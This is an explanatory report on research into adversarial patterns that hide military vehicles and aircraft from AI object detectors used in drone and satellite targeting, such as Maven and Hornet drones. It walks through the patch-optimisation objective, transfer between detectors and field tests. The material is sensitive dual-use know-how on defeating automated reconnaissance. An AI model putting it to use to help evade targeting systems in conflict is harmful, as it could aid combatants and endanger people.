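# Military research on adversarial camouflage against automated reconnaissance, compared with nets and decoys

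## How automated reconnaissance finds a target and how it can be deceived

Automated reconnaissance uses software to find military equipment in pictures from drones, aircraft and satellites. Its central component is the object detector, a program that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Armies took up detectors because their cameras record far more than people can watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

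Armies hid equipment and set out dummies long before reconnaissance was automated. Automated detectors have weaknesses of their own, and defence researchers in the United States, Europe and China have studied ways to exploit them. Their most distinctive idea is the adversarial pattern, which they compute from a detector's responses so that the detector misses or mislabels the object carrying it. In war, armies have mostly relied on nets, paint, tyres and dummies. Each method acts at some point on the path from camera to weapon, and that point largely determines what the method can achieve.

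### From picture to strike

Automated reconnaissance can find a target only if a sensor records it first. Ordinary cameras record visible light, infrared cameras record heat and radar records echoes, so a deception that works on one may not affect another. Newdick (2026) points out in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that paint that interferes with a daylight camera may not interfere with an infrared one, especially at longer wavelengths. Sensors can also be obstructed accidentally. The reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that when the US military tried detectors on small drone boats, spray on the lens sometimes stopped the software from tracking a ship.

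The detector then processes the image. It has learned from a very large number of labelled pictures which colours, textures and gradients go with which label, as Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy explained to the broadcaster RFE/RL. It does best on pictures like those, and its scores become unreliable on pictures unlike them, which are called "out of distribution".

Most detectors produce a long list of possible boxes, many with very low scores. Whoever sets up the system chooses a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a truck that scores 0.4 does not appear on the screen, even if a person would spot it at once in the same picture. Hiding an object from the software usually means lowering its score below the threshold.

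A detector treats video as a run of still frames, so it may find the truck in one frame and lose it in the next. The first detectors that the US military sent to Somalia, in 2017, flickered so badly that the analysts soon stopped using them, Manson told Hendrix. Tracking software links the detector's boxes from frame to frame, so one miss does not lose the truck, and anyone trying to hide it has to defeat the detector in most frames and from many angles. One sensor can also cue another. *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia* (Korshak, 2026) describes how small reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply lines locate trains, fuel stores and air defences and pass the data to strike units.

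If the detector keeps a box, a person usually looks at it. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, a yellow box marks a possible target in live drone or satellite video, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The user can then compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. A lot of judgment is needed between confirming the target and ordering the attack. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, reports that soldiers practise finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, ruling out any that are not lawful, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units.

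### Counting the mistakes

A missed detection, or false negative, is a real target that the detector does not report. A false detection, or false positive, is something the detector wrongly reports as a target. Suppose a drone photographs a depot with 10 trucks, and the detector reports 8 boxes, 6 of them correct. It has missed 4 trucks and made 2 false detections. Its precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of trucks it found, is 6/10, or 0.6.

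Those numbers hold for one threshold only. Rank the 8 boxes by confidence, and suppose the two false ones come fifth and eighth:

| Rank | Real truck? | Trucks found so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | yes | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | no | 4 | 0.80 |
| 6 | yes | 5 | 0.83 |
| 7 | yes | 6 | 0.86 |
| 8 | no | 6 | 0.75 |

A stricter threshold that kept only the top six boxes would raise precision to 0.83 and cut recall to 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes this trade-off in one score from 0 to 1. The average precision for trucks is the sum of the precision values at the six rows where the detector found a new truck, divided by 10, the number of trucks actually there. It comes to 0.57, with the four missed trucks adding nothing to the sum. mAP is the mean of the average precision over all object classes. Benchmarks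 differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve and how closely a box must fit the object to count as correct, so scores from different tests are not always comparable.

A fall in mean average precision (mAP) does not directly show how many trucks a pattern would save. A drone in the field runs at one confidence threshold, while mAP covers the whole range. A pattern that cuts mAP from 0.6 to 0.3 may have hidden half the trucks, or it may have slightly lowered the detector's confidence in all of them and added some false detections.

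### Targeting with detectors in 2026

In AI-assisted targeting, detectors find or propose targets, and a person usually approves the strike. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to run detectors on drone video that nobody had time to watch. The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which now shows the detectors' output on one map with other intelligence and drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

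In an exercise in late 2020, passing the data on one target from Maven to a missile unit took 743 minutes; by August 2024 it took less than one, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Probasco found that a cell of about 20 people could match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. By September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

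Maven's accuracy is harder to establish. In April 2024, *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent summary of American press reports, reported, citing Bloomberg, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, Maven about 60%, and Maven in snow only 30%. Developers have had more than two years to improve on that, so the figures are a poor guide to the present system. The drop in snow is still instructive, because snow halved the score even though nobody designed it to defeat a detector. Manson recalls in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that in February 2022 the software had not been prepared for Ukraine, snow or tanks. American teams collected fresh satellite images, including some of the Russian column outside Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the detectors overnight. Probasco describes soldiers in later exercises who noticed the software getting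 worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to repair it, so a weakness of this kind can be severe but short-lived.

Older figures seem to conflict. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% a week into the first combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's 2026 review of Manson's book, reports that the early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true if they measure different rates. For example, if a detector reports 20 boxes for 10 trucks and gets 8 right, it has found 80% of the trucks, but 60% of its boxes are wrong. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the source states which rate it measures.

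Ukraine has put detectors on the weapon itself. The best-known example is the Hornet, a small fixed-wing attack drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy that reportedly costs $6,000, according to RFE/RL. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the Azov corps said that the basic version flies up to 50 km, but that Ukrainian units rebuild its engine and communications themselves and can now reach 250 km. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukrainian forces used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, most of them with AI guidance.

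The Hornet drone's operator sees possible targets marked in green, preselected ones in purple and the one chosen for attack in red, after which the drone steers itself in, according to Forsal's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet* (2026), a Polish report that draws on the German newspaper Bild. A Janes analyst says in Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) that the software learned from thousands of hours of war footage of Russian equipment. Machine guidance also reaches cheaper drones. Amir's *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (2026) describes a $500-class Ukrainian model that has it for the final approach, so any method of deceiving such drones has to be cheap too.

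### Hiding what is there, showing what is not

Deception can work on this chain by hiding real equipment, which produces missed detections, or by showing false equipment. Nets hide an object by covering its outline and surface, and paint hides it by breaking up or changing its appearance. Nets and dull paint can work on people as well as on software. Adversarial patterns hide an object by exploiting how a particular detector calculates its scores, and they need not look like camouflage to a person.

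Showing uses decoys, such as inflatable tanks or dummy launchers, to produce false detections that the enemy will take for real equipment. If 10 good dummies are placed among the 10 trucks in the depot, and the detector boxes dummies as readily as trucks, it will add about 6 boxes. Its precision will fall from 0.75 to 6/14, or 0.43, although it will find as many real trucks as before. The enemy then has to work out which of the detected targets are worth a missile.

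This can happen even when the software works as intended. Army Times reports that the target Maven's algorithm picked out in the 2020 exercise was an inflatable tank, which the Marines' missile unit then hit. (OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), summarising a Bloomberg feature about a 2020 test at the same base, says the target was a decommissioned tank.) Marking an inflatable tank as a target counts as a success in training but is a false detection in war.

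### Where the person sits

A human check catches false detections much better than missed ones. An analyst can reject a haystack that the software has marked as a target, but if the software misses a truck, there is no detection to check. Probably nobody looks at that part of the image, because the system is meant to spare people from watching everything. An adversarial pattern can therefore defeat a system that includes a careful analyst, provided the analyst comes after the detector. Deceiving the system with a decoy is harder because the decoy must fool both the detector and the analyst, though even one that the analyst eventually recognizes has taken up the analyst's time.

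The pattern loses most of its value when a person watches the raw video. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a human can easily see through the bold paint that confuses a classifier. Newdick adds that such paint stands out far more than ordinary green, so it helps only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. Newdick thinks it is meant for when a drone searches alone, and that it matters less once the attack has begun. By then the operator may already have chosen the truck, and the software only has to follow it.

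An analyst may also find a truck that the detector missed if an intercepted radio message or a radar return points to the right stretch of road. Maven exists partly to combine such leads.

Sources disagree about how carefully people check the algorithm's proposals. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but Manson's reporting suggests otherwise. According to Kraus, one officer described approving proposals in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Manson's view that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the pace rises. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Each target may get more time than that, because many teams work in parallel and planners will have chosen some targets long before, but the pace makes the worry hard to dismiss. Hurried reviewers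 are also less likely to spot a decoy.

A correct detection can also mislead. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. According to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said all three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The software had correctly found a vehicle, but someone else had to judge whether the people inside were a threat. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

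Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). The written US policy is looser and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson reads as closer to supervision. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every drone strike. The Azov officer said this was the unit's policy, but acknowledged that the drone can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator. Jamming is a constant reason to use that ability. Ukraine's defence ministry presents AI as a way to keep long-range drones working under heavy electronic warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic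 warfare* (2026). If a drone loses its link and continues alone, a camouflage pattern or a dummy needs to fool only the software.

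## How an adversarial pattern makes a detector miss an object

An adversarial pattern lowers an object's confidence score below the detector's threshold. Many detectors, including older versions of YOLO, calculate that score by multiplying an objectness score, which estimates whether a bounding box contains any object, by a class probability, which estimates whether the object is, for example, a truck.

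Suppose a drone's detector gives a truck an objectness score of 0.90 and a class probability of 0.95. Their product is 0.86, which is above the detection threshold of 0.5, so the software reports the truck. Now suppose a pattern on the roof cuts the objectness score to 0.40 and leaves the class probability unchanged. The product falls to 0.38, and the software no longer reports the truck.

### Training in reverse

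To train a detector, software runs it on labelled pictures, compares its boxes with the correct ones, and adjusts the millions of numbers inside it, called weights, to make its next answer slightly better. Making an adversarial pattern uses the same method, but the weights stay fixed and the software adjusts the pattern instead. The software starts with random colours, pastes the pattern onto the object in a picture, runs the detector, and calculates which small colour change to each pixel would lower the detector's score for the object. It makes those changes and repeats the process many times on more pictures.

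Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used this method to hide people from a YOLO detector behind a patterned square about 40 cm wide, held in front of the body. When they lowered only the class probability, the detector still found 78% of the people, close to the 87% it found behind a square of random noise. When they lowered only the objectness score, it found 26%. Lowering the class probability tends to make the detector swap one label for another. One of their patches came out looking like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. The detector still draws a box around a mislabelled soldier, and an analyst may decide to look at it. Some newer detectors have no separate objectness score, so pattern makers lower the class scores directly.

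A detector is harder to fool than software that gives one label to a whole picture. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains that a detector considers hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidate boxes for each object and keeps only the best. If a pattern suppresses only the best box, the second best takes its place, so the pattern has to suppress them all at once.

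A patch on one part of a vehicle can make a detector miss the vehicle because the score of each box depends on a wide area of the image. It is less clear which cues the patch destroys. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an older view that such detectors rely mostly on texture, and newer experiments suggesting that they rely on local shape.

### The best pattern on average

A pattern that beats the detector in one photograph may fail in the next, when the drone has moved or the sun has gone in. Researchers therefore look for the pattern that does best on average. In general form, they

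minimise over P: E[ S(x, t, P) ] + a·N(P) + b·V(P) + c·C(P)

P is the pattern, x is a picture from a large collection, and t is one set of viewing conditions: the pattern's position, apparent size and rotation, the brightness of the light, and the noise the camera adds. S is the highest score the detector gives with the pattern in place, and E is the average over all the pictures and conditions. N, V and C are penalties for patterns that would be hard to print, too finely speckled or the wrong colour, and the weights a, b and c set how much each penalty counts.

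Averaging a detector's scores over several viewing angles can change which pattern is best. For example, one pattern might lower a truck's score to 0.05 from directly overhead but leave it at 0.80 from an angle, while a duller pattern gives 0.35 from both. The first is far better from overhead, but its average is 0.43, against 0.35 for the second. At a threshold of 0.5, only the second hides the truck in both views.

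Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this averaging in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and called it "expectation over transformation". They printed a plastic turtle whose computed colouring made an image classifier label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. A baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100. They also found that the wider the range of conditions a pattern must survive, the more it has to change the object's appearance.

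The average also covers only the conditions the researcher included. A pattern computed for clean, sharp images may not work when there is mud or the camera has a different lens. Tracking software can also bridge a single missed frame, so a low average may not be enough if missed and detected frames alternate. Huang and colleagues added a term that rewards long unbroken runs of missed frames. In physical tests, their clothing for pedestrians cut a YOLO detector's mean confidence from 84% to 39%.

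### What the limits cost

The printability penalty N sums the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can produce. Its effect is hard to isolate. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, kept its weight fixed and acknowledge that they cannot tell how it interacts with the other terms.

One test varied the smoothness penalty V, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. With no smoothing, strips laid around a car in overhead pictures lowered its objectness score by 33% on average. Moderate smoothing increased the reduction to about 80%, but with the heaviest smoothing it fell back to 47%, as the pattern was then close to one flat colour. Wu and colleagues suggest that moderate smoothing helps because a patch loses many of its pixels when the software shrinks it to fit an object,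 and smoothing makes the remaining ones more effective.

Woo and Lee also tried adding simulated fog, rain and snow to the conditions they averaged over in training. For a patch on the car's roof, the mean score reduction dropped from 73% to 54%, and they concluded that weather training was unnecessary and possibly harmful. Measured by mean average precision (mAP), however, the weather-trained patch was slightly better. On pictures without added weather, it lowered the detector's mAP to 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary patch.

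### Computed, or merely unusual

Almost anything unusual on a vehicle's roof will make a detector slightly less accurate, because it covers part of the vehicle and makes the image less like the training images. To show that an adversarial pattern does more than this, a study has to compare it with a non-adversarial pattern of the same size in the same place.

Wu and colleagues tested several patches against the YOLO version they had computed their pattern for. The detector's average precision for people was 0.64 with no patch, 0.52 with random colours, 0.48 with plain grey and 0.11 with the computed pattern. They also tried a piece of Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte* because it looks much like the computed pattern to a person, but it lowered average precision only to 0.43.

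An uncomputed patch sometimes reduces detection substantially. In Woo and Lee's test, the detector's mAP on cars was 0.56 with no patch, 0.20 with a patch of random colours on the roof and 0.06 with a computed one. The random patch lowered mAP by 0.36, compared with 0.50 for the computed patch. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns, which fits their score reductions (29% for the random patch, 73% for the computed one) better than it fits the mAP figures.

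An unusual pattern can also exploit a detector's weakness by chance. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, found that all 28 detectors they tested were sensitive to a particular mid-grey. They suspect this is because training software often fills the gaps between pictures with that grey.

A merely unusual pattern may therefore work, but its maker has little reason to expect it to, and the defender can make it familiar to the detector by adding a few pictures of it to the training set. A computed pattern targets a weakness that its maker has measured in a specific detector. This makes it much stronger against that detector, but its effect on other detectors is a separate question.

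### The Dutch study of 2020

TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, made the first attempt to hide aircraft from overhead detectors in this way, working with the Dutch defence ministry and several universities. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) wrote that aircraft are too large to cover quickly with nets, and that a net often leaves a recognisable outline. They tried instead to deceive the software that screens drone pictures before an analyst sees them.

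They used DOTA, a public collection of about 2,800 large images from Google Earth and satellites. They cut the images into smaller tiles, computed the patches on 2,200 tiles containing aircraft and tested them on another 850. The detector was YOLOv2, already trained on DOTA. They used the method of Thys and colleagues, but rotated the patches through all angles during the computation, since an aircraft seen from above can point in any direction. Computing each patch took about 30 hours on one graphics card. For each configuration, they also tested a patch of random noise in the same place as a control.

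| Patch | Width and height, as a share of the box around the aircraft | Average precision with noise patch | Average precision with computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% × 20% | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% × 10% | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% × 20% | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The large patch hid aircraft almost completely, but a noise patch of the same size also reduced detection considerably. The small patch is the more convincing result because noise at that size had little effect. Placing the patch on the ground beside the aircraft, which would be easiest for a crew, was much less effective. Two even smaller patches, with about the same total area as the small one, worked no better than the single small patch. Steering the design of a small patch towards duller colours removed most of its effect. When shrunk to the small size, the large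 patch lowered average precision by 0.24 compared with noise, while the patch computed for that size lowered it by 0.56.

One pattern worked for all types of aircraft, which would simplify printing and storage. The researchers added every patch to the images digitally and had not yet put a printed one on a real aircraft. They expected the effect to carry over because printed patches had worked in tests with people.

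The scoring was also generous, because they took whatever the detector found in the untouched images as the truth and so counted only aircraft that YOLOv2 could already find. They compared the noise patch to a camouflage net, but a net covers the whole aircraft, while the patch covers a few per cent of the bounding box. They concluded that patches "seem to be a more practical solution" than nets without testing a net.

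### Hiding the patch from people

A bright patch on a grey aircraft is easy for a person to see. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) objected that a military was unlikely to use patches as conspicuous as the Dutch ones, and that the patches stuck out beyond the aircraft. Even a patch a fifth as wide as the box can stick out, because an airliner's fuselage is much narrower than a fifth of its wingspan.

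Wise and Plested, at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, added a colour limit, the term C in the objective. Their software used a standard formula to estimate how different the patch's colours would look to a human eye from the part of the picture it covered. It alternated between steps that made the patch better at deceiving the detector and steps that reduced this colour difference.

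Without a patch, the detector's mAP for aircraft was almost 1.00. An ordinary adversarial patch reduced it to 0.07, and the colour-limited patch did the same with a colour difference about a third lower. The patches became less effective when the researchers devoted more of the computing steps to colour. In shorter runs, as the colour difference fell from 2,635 to 1,809 and then to 854 on their scale, the mAP rose from 0.11 to 0.36 and then to 0.68. A plain white rectangle gave 0.69, so the patch that came closest to blending in was no more useful against the detector than a blank sheet.

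"Imperceptible" is also too strong a word for the best patch, whose colour difference of 2,855 was still more than half that of the white rectangle. The test was entirely digital and used only five photographs of aircraft, with a separate patch for each and full knowledge of the detector. It shows that a colour-limited patch can be fitted to a particular photograph, but it is little evidence of whether one painted pattern would hide an aircraft in thousands of others.

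Later work made up for dull colours by covering more of the object. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes patterns made only of colours from fixed camouflage palettes, so the computation could change only the shapes. As a patch in the middle of a person, such a pattern lowered average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 more than a random pattern in the same colours. When it covered all the clothing of computer-generated people, average precision fell from between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on the palette, to below 0.30.

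The shapes and colours worked only together. Repainting the same shapes in another palette removed nearly all of the effect, so fading, dust or a bad batch of dye could well weaken it too. Small shifts in a single colour reduced it less. This study was also entirely digital. Outdoor tests with printed patches have since measured how much of the effect survives a real camera and how easily people notice the patches.

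### Knowing the enemy's detector

The strongest results so far all come from the white-box case, in which the maker of the pattern has the detector and its weights and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the score. In the black-box case, the maker can at most send the detector pictures and see its output. The maker can still improve a pattern by testing small changes and keeping those that lower the score, but this takes a great many queries. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) proposes a method that works within a fixed number of queries, and *ColorFD* (2026) tests a black-box method on aircraft seen from above.

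An army usually cannot query the enemy's detector, because it runs on the enemy's drones and servers. Adhikari and colleagues noted that the detector analysing the drone footage is unknown beforehand, and Wise and Plested recommended black-box tests for the same reason. An army might recover the software from a captured drone, but it may soon be out of date. American contractors retrained Maven's detectors overnight in February 2022. The army therefore usually has to compute the pattern on a stand-in detector and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a detector it was not computed for.

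Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, show how much the maker's knowledge is worth. They hid cars from an overhead camera with a patch on the roof, and varied what the maker of the patch knew:

| What the maker had | Detector under attack | Mean confidence without patch | Mean confidence with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact detector | YOLOv3, retrained on pictures from the site | 0.96 | 0.14 |
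| The general car detector it was built from | The same | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| A different detector | YOLOv11n, retrained on the same pictures | 0.66 | 0.55 |

In the middle row, the maker had only the deployed detector's parent model, yet the average car still scored below the usual threshold of 0.5. Retraining on local pictures had not removed the weakness that the detector inherited. Armies could realistically face this problem, since many detectors begin as models that anyone can download. In the last row, the defender used a different and much smaller detector, and the average car stayed above the threshold, but this detector was worse at finding cars in the first place.

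Results on whether patterns transfer between detectors have long been mixed. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to detectors of a very different design. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) reports that patches made for YOLOv2 failed completely on Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, two detectors of another type, and succeeded only 10 to 14% of the time on YOLOv3, the next version of YOLOv2. But Wu and colleagues had found that a pattern made for YOLOv2 cut the average precision of two Faster R-CNN detectors from about 0.80 to 0.21.

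Their patterns did worse in the opposite direction. Those made for Faster R-CNN left YOLOv3 at 0.38 to 0.58, compared with 0.66 for a plain grey patch. They also computed patterns against several detectors at once, since the enemy's detector may be unknown, but this did not always help. A pattern computed on YOLOv2 and a Faster R-CNN detector together left YOLOv3 at 0.39, while one computed on YOLOv2 alone left it at 0.18.

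Later studies have clarified how well patches transfer between detectors, but have not fully settled the question. In a 2024 study, Bayer and his co-authors computed 280 patches and tested them on all 28 detectors. Patches computed on larger models usually transferred better than those computed on smaller models in the same family, and patches from two designs outside the main YOLO line transferred poorly. The Voronoi patterns, computed on a single YOLOv10 model, lowered average precision on YOLO versions 9 to 12 by 0.37 on average, ranging from 0.18 to 0.51.

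*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches made against YOLO detectors also work well against Faster R-CNN, and vice versa. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), however, found that patches not made for detectors lowered the mAP of five detectors by only 0.03 to 0.04. The drop grew to between 0.16 and 0.21 when the researchers also added natural noise to the images, though the noise itself caused some of that drop.

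Some of the disagreement arises because the studies used different patches, objects and measures. A pattern can transfer well, especially between related detectors, but nobody can count on this for a particular pair of detectors without testing it, and an army cannot run that test before the drones arrive.

Public studies probably make transfer look easier than it would be in war. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on 21 detectors, all trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Earlier work it cites found that attacks transfer better between detectors that share more training data. A military detector trained on its own side's drone footage of armoured vehicles shares much less training data with any stand-in model the other side can download.

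The same 2026 study also tested whether retraining a detector protects it against adversarial patches. The researchers retrained a detector on their patches, computed new patches against the retrained version, and repeated the cycle up to five times. Retraining helped against the patches used in training, but new ones still lowered the detector's performance, which never fully recovered. An army with access to the current detector could therefore keep finding new patterns, but without that access it would have to design them against a version that the enemy may already have replaced.

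## American tests of adversarial patterns in aerial images

Researchers added the Dutch and Australian patches for aircraft to photographs digitally and never made physical versions. To hide a real vehicle, someone has to print or paint the pattern, and it has to work in images taken from the air. Researchers at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, tried this in the California desert and failed. Two other American studies, one from an investor that serves the intelligence agencies and one with the Army's research laboratory, tested patterns only on computer-generated or computer-altered images. Such studies can show how strong a pattern might be, but not whether it would still work outdoors.

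### The desert test

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, a RAND study sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector. All four were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Three had further training on overhead images: satellite pictures at 30 cm per pixel (the xView collection), pictures of cars taken from aircraft at 15 cm per pixel (COWC), and drone footage of a Humvee that RAND had filmed in the desert for an earlier project. None of these images closely matched the test site. The researchers thought this realistic, since many users will have to rely on a lightly retrained public model.

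For each detector they computed two patches, one 160 pixels wide and one 320. Their method did not aim to lower the score of the object carrying the patch. It made the detector's whole output as wrong as possible, and the patches did this mostly by attracting false boxes to themselves. In some pictures the detector also lost real vehicles nearby. The patches worked well when the researchers pasted them into each detector's own test images:

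| Patch pasted into the image | mAP, satellite images | mAP, aircraft images | mAP, drone images of the Humvee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Small, random colours | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Small, computed | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Large, random colours | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Large, computed | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The fourth detector, trained only on COCO, scored 0.00 on overhead pictures even without a patch.

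The large patch cut mAP to nearly zero on both the aircraft and the drone images, but for different reasons. On the aircraft images, the detector missed the cars, and its average recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01. On the drone images, average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found the Humvee, but it reported so many false objects that its precision collapsed.

The team then printed the main patches on matte paper 1.2 m square and others on fabric and on paper as small as A5. They fixed patches to the roof of a Jeep Wrangler and laid others on the ground along its route, on a property in Kern County with cabins, a garage and Joshua trees. A drone followed the Jeep, mostly at about 120 m, and recorded 22 video sequences. Hartnett and colleagues ran all four detectors on the images and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. No false boxes appeared on the patches,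 and the detectors still found the Jeep.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), RAND's longer account of the same test, is slightly more positive about the patches. It reports that they distracted the detectors when the drone was low, so that at about 30 m the detectors boxed the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Above that height the distraction stopped. The two accounts are compatible if "as intended" means hiding vehicles or filling the patch with false boxes, since splitting the Jeep into two boxes does neither and an analyst would still look at it.

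Because the patches had failed completely, the researchers checked for mistakes. They photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, and the detector reported false objects, so printing had not ruined the patterns. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the scenery had not caused the failure. But when they took a phone picture of the Jeep with several patches on it, the detector did not report false objects.

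They concluded that the most likely cause was scale. At 30 cm per pixel, a patch 160 pixels wide represents a square 48 m across, and the printed sheet was 40 times smaller. The drone's height also changed the patch's apparent size. To test how much scale could matter, they resized a pasted patch, or the image behind it, to 89.5% of its original size, and the patch's effect disappeared.

The test is a poor guide to what a determined army could do. A patch that attracts detection boxes is an odd choice for hiding a vehicle, as Hartnett and colleagues admit, but they put it on the Jeep because this gave them many backgrounds. They computed all but one of the patches without averaging over viewing conditions. Averaging the remaining patch over sizes from half to double did not help, but that range is small compared with a factor of 40. The satellite detector was also weak, scoring 0.05 where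 the baseline model for the same data scored about 0.22. Hartnett and colleagues claim only that earlier research made it look easier to design a working printed pattern than it is, not that it is impossible.

### A contrary result from Australia

The main contrary evidence comes from Adelaide. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patches for three cars and filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 m up and from a drone at 60 m. They used either a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the roof or three strips, each 3.2 m long, on the ground around the car. The detector was a YOLOv3 that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars.

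On the street below the balcony, the roof patches cut the cars' average objectness score by 66 to 80%. In the car park under the drone, the score fell by 79% for the blue car, 49% for the grey one and 25% for the white one. Cars in the car park had scored above 0.9 without patches, so the white car would still have averaged about 0.7, well above the usual threshold of 0.5.

These results are much better than RAND's, and the test conditions explain a good deal of the difference. Like RAND, Du and colleagues had full knowledge of the detector, but they also computed their patches on pictures of the same street and car park used in the tests, taken from the same heights. They averaged over size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and aimed to lower the score of the car carrying the patch. Someone guarding a fixed depot could photograph it from above in advance, though without knowing how high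 the enemy's drone will fly, but the crew of a moving truck could not prepare in this way.

The outdoor test also lacked a control. Du and colleagues tested posters of random colours only digitally, where the posters lowered the score by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. The printed patches lowered it much more than that on the street. In the car park, however, the patches on the grey and white cars did no better than the random posters had done digitally, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the pattern.

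Woo and Lee's ground strips worked better than their roof patch in digital tests but worse outdoors. Digitally, the strips cut the score by 81% and the roof patch by 71%. Outdoors, with the cars parked in the sun, the strips cut it by 57% for the grey car and 25% for the white one, while the roof patch cut it by 75% and 72%. They suggest that strips suffer more from small placement errors, changes of viewpoint and partial covering, while a roof patch stays aligned with the car.

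### What weakens a pattern outdoors

From 120 m straight up, a small drone's camera would average away nearly all the detail in RAND's 1.2 m sheet, whose design started out 160 or 320 pixels wide. Such a camera typically has a field of view of about 84 degrees, so from that height a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers about 220 m of ground, or 11 cm per pixel, and the sheet would be about 11 pixels across. From 30 m it would be about 43 pixels across, which fits the height at which RAND's patches stopped distracting the detectors. In a satellite picture at 30 cm per pixel, it would be 4 pixels across.

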